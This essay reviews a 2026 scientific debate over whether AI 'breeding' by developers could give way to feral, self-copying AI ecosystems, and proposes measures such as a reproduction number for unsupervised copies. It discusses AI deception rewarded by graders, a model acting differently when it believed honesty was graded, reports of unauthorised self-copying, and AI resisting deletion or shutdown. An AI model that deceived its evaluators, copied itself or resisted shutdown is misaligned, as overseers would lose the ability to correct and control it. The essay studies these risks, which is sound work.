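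Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. This doesn't make them safe. An army could breed a very lethal AI while keeping complete control of its reproduction, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

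Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition makes products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed Pan Am's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation.

These examples show that competition can be compatible with safety, but they are favourable cases. An air crash is obvious and harms the airline's own customers. The harm from an AI system may be hard to notice or fall on people other than its users, and GPT-4o's flattery appealed to the users it misled. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI can fail in countless ways and its developers understand much less about how it works. They point out that breeders have worked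 with similar ignorance for thousands of years, sometimes with bad results. Domesticated potatoes, for example, have often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

Boudry and Friederich object to the argument that a clever AI might pretend to be docile so that people would keep copying it. They reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument is circular. Their objection works against the claim that AIs will scheme to survive, but not against the kind of deception in Harris's model, which requires no motive and spreads because evaluators reward it.

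Boudry and Friederich are right that selfishness doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions. But a weaker form of Hendrycks's point about competition still holds, because people can choose every AI system deliberately and still get an overall result that none of them wanted. Butler made much the same point about machines in 1863. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can have such results, but see no reason to expect this process to produce AI systems that seek power. Hendrycks has given reasons why it might, such as the advantage of being hard to switch off, but hasn't shown that these outweigh people's preference for systems they can control.

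### The warning about evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a new warning in *PNAS*. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. They contrast the breeder scenario, which Harris's model describes, with the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody controls the copying, as in Tierra.

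Müller, Steels and Szathmáry agree that the breeder scenario is less dangerous, according to The Brighter Side of News, but they doubt that it will last. One reason is that AI developers select for intelligence, the main advantage that lets people control other species. Farmers who select cows for milk or maize for larger cobs don't make either better at escaping. Thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control, but the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that breeding AI for intelligence will make it harder to control.

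Another reason is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unwanted copies of an AI program are running, and ten happen to be impossible to delete. A clean-up that deletes 99.9% of the others leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and the ten resistant ones, which now make up 1% of the total. A second clean-up leaves about one ordinary copy, so the resistant ones make up 91%. If the survivors then multiply, nearly all of their descendants will be resistant. The clean-ups would have worked if no copy had been resistant, so their success depends heavily on how much the copies vary.

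AI could also evolve much faster than living things, partly because developers can build what one system has learned into the next. They can store an improvement in an adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to a model) or merge the weights of several models, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from one another. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a further step, in which a language model works out what it would need to survive and replicate, then finds code that provides it.

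Boudry and Friederich argue that deliberate changes and borrowing from rivals make AI evolution less Darwinian, and so less likely to produce selfish systems. Müller and colleagues argue that the same features make it faster and more alarming. Both conclusions can be true, because guided variation speeds up evolution towards whatever the guide is aiming for. Developers who guide it get what they want sooner. An AI that guided its own variation to spread would be more dangerous than any blindly mutating program, even though its evolution would be less like textbook natural selection.

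Müller and colleagues think an AI could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread. The cyanobacteria that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen made much of the Earth uninhabitable for earlier organisms simply by thriving. An AI population that copied itself efficiently could likewise take resources that people need, even if it had no hostility towards them.

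Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith developed the theory of "major transitions" in evolution, which are rare changes in how life stores information or organises itself into larger units. The *PNAS* paper suggests that evolvable AI could become another one, but notes that people still maintain the computers AI runs on and that self-improving AI systems have so far mostly been confined to closed test environments.

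### Many breeders or an ecosystem?

The paper also criticised Boudry and Friederich directly. Boudry replied in a long essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes the main objections and later became a shorter *PNAS* commentary. One objection is that nobody has central control over open-weight models. Companies, hobbyists and criminals can all copy and modify them, so the process looks more like ecology than farming. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps people clicking, and an attacker for whatever gets past a filter.

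Boudry replies that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding, as when medieval farmers developed crop varieties. If users want different things from AI, they will probably select for different traits, as dog owners did, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will become power-hungry. An AI that a criminal breeds for fraud may do great harm, but the criminal is responsible, just as tobacco companies were responsible for making cigarettes more addictive.

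The answer is good but incomplete, because diversity helps only if people's different aims don't all reward the same trait. A fraudster, an advertiser and an army want different things from AI, but all might prefer a system that keeps working when somebody tries to stop it. Dog owners had no comparable reason to breed dogs that nobody could catch. Even if people are responsible for every harmful trait, that may not help those who are harmed.

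Boudry's main example on intelligence is chess. Programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and the best ones now far outplay any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to switch off. This shows that a system can become more skilled without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board. An AI agent that can write software and use the internet has many more ways to get round obstacles, including those people put there on purpose, so we can infer little about such agents from chess.

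Boudry also argues that misbehaviour lowers an AI's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that deceive people. Competition may even push laboratories towards better alignment, since customers prefer reliable systems. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results fits this account. However, retraining does not select against deception that goes unnoticed.

Boudry does agree with Müller and colleagues that debates about AI risk should draw more on evolution, and that they focus too much on whether AI reaches human-level intelligence. He makes both points in the essay and in its magazine version, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

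### What a tester can see

The commentary came out in July with a short response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour. They call this "phenotypic" testing, after phenotype, the biological term for an organism's visible traits. Such testing can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

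Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every million uses. The chance that n independent tests will all go well is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

A system that fails on average once in a million uses has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure. If people then used it 100 million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. More tests would help only if they resembled the situations in which the system fails.

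Boudry answered that all breeders worked this way until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years by looking at them, without knowing anything about genes. This is true, but breeding dogs is less risky. A dog with a rare fault hurts a few people at most, whereas a fault in a popular AI model is present in every copy. A dog also can't work out what the judges at a dog show are looking for. In the experiment on OpenAI's o3, by contrast, a late stage of the model kept its promises much more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

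Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think regulators should plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle covers the risks of a technology but not the risks of going without it. In 2021, for example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued.

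Boudry supports the narrowest proposal, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and few people would lose much by it, so the disagreement about precaution makes little difference there. It matters a great deal for the broadest proposal, from Müller and colleagues, who want central human control over AI reproduction to be absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. That seems incompatible with open-weight models, which many people find useful, so governments would need stronger evidence to justify giving them up.

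### Does an AI have anything to gain?

The sharpest disagreement in July was about deception. Müller and colleagues think that an AI could use deception to gain leverage over people, and then use that leverage to acquire further abilities, including replication. Boudry thinks that this misunderstands what deception is. A moth whose wings imitate a predator's eyes doesn't know that it is deceiving anything, but its genes benefit because moths with better imitations leave more offspring. A language model that produces a falsehood gets no such benefit. It has learned from human writing, so it produces lies where a person might lie, much as it produces declarations of love in a romantic story.

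Boudry supports this with an essay by Drexler, who in 1986 described engineering as a form of evolution. Drexler now argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. The intermediate versions in a training run don't have to find food or avoid being eaten. Drexler adds that many AI products are loose collections of models. A product may start dozens of them for one task and shut them down afterwards, so no single lasting system exists that could come to value its own survival.

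This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to acquire an animal's will to live just because developers select it. It is less effective against the broader worry about harmful behaviour. Selection on parameters can produce traits that nobody wanted, such as following wrong hints or aiming at the grader's approval, even if the model has nothing to gain from them. After training, people also select whole systems when they choose which model to release, buy or download. At present a system's spread depends on pleasing those people. If it came to depend on avoiding deletion, Drexler's description would no longer fit.

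Boudry's claim that AI systems wait passively for instructions is also becoming less true. A reader of the essay pointed out that AI agents already pursue goals, and for longer and longer periods. An agent that works on a task for days still got the task from a person, but it has many more chances to treat being switched off as an obstacle.

### If AI went feral

Animals that escape human control and breed on their own are called feral. Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately. The *PNAS* paper said that no known agent could fully replicate itself, but by July Müller and colleagues could cite reports of AI systems copying themselves, sometimes without authorisation. They claim only that this ability makes the ecosystem scenario possible, not that the systems had evolved to copy themselves.

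Both sides expect feral AI to be very hard to eradicate, because every attempt would favour the copies that survived it. They disagree about what would follow. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. People could also use well-behaved AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

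The biological comparison is weaker than it looks. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, so lasting parasites tend to leave some alive. Feral AI would need computers and electricity, but it would need people only while they kept these running. Boudry mentions a more worrying exception, the large mammals that early humans hunted to extinction. He answers that mammoths had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side. That depends on the domesticated AI staying loyal and being at least roughly as capable as the feral kind.

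A feral AI might keep much of its trained helpfulness for a while. One of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs are descended from animals people bred, and still wag their tails and behave more gently than wolves. How long the AI's helpfulness lasted would depend on how quickly its copies changed and whether being helpful hindered their spread.

### Would autonomous AI evolve whatever its designers wanted?

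*Deconfusing AI and evolution* makes a stronger claim than any of those in *PNAS*. It holds that fully autonomous AI, which could maintain and reproduce itself, would evolve regardless of what its designers intended. A common argument for this view is that designers can correct only the effects they can measure and predict, while selection acts on every effect that helps some part of the system persist. Some effects that designers miss will help the machinery last, and these will accumulate. Over time, the machinery would make its surroundings more suitable for machines, and those conditions may be deadly to people.

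Even a perfectly well-meaning AI would face this problem, so the argument doesn't rely on AI being selfish or deceptive. A reader objected that the argument doesn't show how soon control would fail. Human extinction is also inevitable because of the second law of thermodynamics, but nobody needs to plan for that now. If control has a 1% chance of failing each year, it is more likely than not to fail within 70 years. If the yearly chance is one in a million, it takes almost 700,000 years to reach the same odds.

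*Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* warns against assuming that machine evolution must be slow because biological evolution was, since code spreads between machines much faster than genes spread through a species. But fast copying doesn't by itself produce fast change. Computers can check that a copy is exact and discard it if it isn't, which removes nearly all random variation. The argument is most plausible for systems that keep learning, because they would still change. Without an estimate of how fast they would drift and how well they could correct themselves, the argument gives little guidance about what to do in the next few decades.

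### Measuring evolvability

A regulator who accepted the distinction between breeders and ecosystems would still need to know when a system was moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, published a week after the exchange between Boudry and Müller's team, propose checking each system for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances of itself without help.
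- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
- Something selects among the versions, such as a benchmark, user engagement, sales or the ability to avoid detection.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser, a cloud computing account or a robot.

Most existing rules are based on how capable a model is and what people will use it for. Rana and Singh would also ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" A modest model that met all five conditions could be a greater evolutionary risk than a far more capable one that people regularly restart from the same saved copy. Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep records of ancestry covering prompts, memories, adapters and merged models. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing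 or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require tests showing that people can still shut a system down in unfamiliar conditions.

These rules are sensible, but most are prohibitions rather than numerical thresholds. Many ordinary AI agents already have several of the five properties to some degree, so a regulator would also need to know how much of each is too much. A measure from epidemiology might help. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that each infected person infects. For AI, R could be the average number of working copies that an unsupervised copy makes before somebody stops it. If each copy would make three more but defenders block 80% of them, R is 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. If they block only 60%, R is 1.2, and one copy becomes about 95 after 25 rounds of copying.

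The number would change as defenders improved and the programs varied, and nobody could measure it safely outside a closed test environment. It would still distinguish an isolated act of self-copying, which Boudry can regard as a fault in a domesticated system, from a population that can sustain itself.

### What would settle the dispute?

Boudry and Müller and colleagues agree that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, that governments should forbid people to release such systems, and that breeding is safer for as long as people control it. They disagree mainly about how long people will keep that control. Boudry's forecast would look wrong if AI systems sustained themselves for many generations without people's help, buying or otherwise obtaining their own computing power. Müller and colleagues' view would look weaker if AI systems could easily copy themselves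 for a long period, but every unsupervised population quickly died out.

The claim that breeding for intelligence weakens control is easier to test, because testing it doesn't require anything to escape. Researchers could give successive generations of models the same hidden tests of whether they accept correction and shutdown, and check whether the more capable ones do worse. The results so far are mixed. o3 sided more with the grader in the later stages of its training, but Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, never cheated in Vaid's experiments. A fair test would have to separate the effect of capability from that of safety training and use situations that the models didn't recognise as tests.

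Researchers could also study what happens to open-weight models after release. If Boudry is right about many breeders, the most downloaded modified versions should differ in many ways, as dog breeds do. If these versions instead became steadily harder to monitor or switch off, whatever their use, they would look more like the ecosystem that Müller and colleagues describe.

Proof that people still control every act of copying would not satisfy Hendrycks, because competition may dictate how they use that control. The relevant evidence is what companies do when their most capable model is also the hardest to control. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but soon released a successor. If a company withheld such a model for a year while rivals took its customers, that would be much stronger evidence that people, rather than competition, are in charge.
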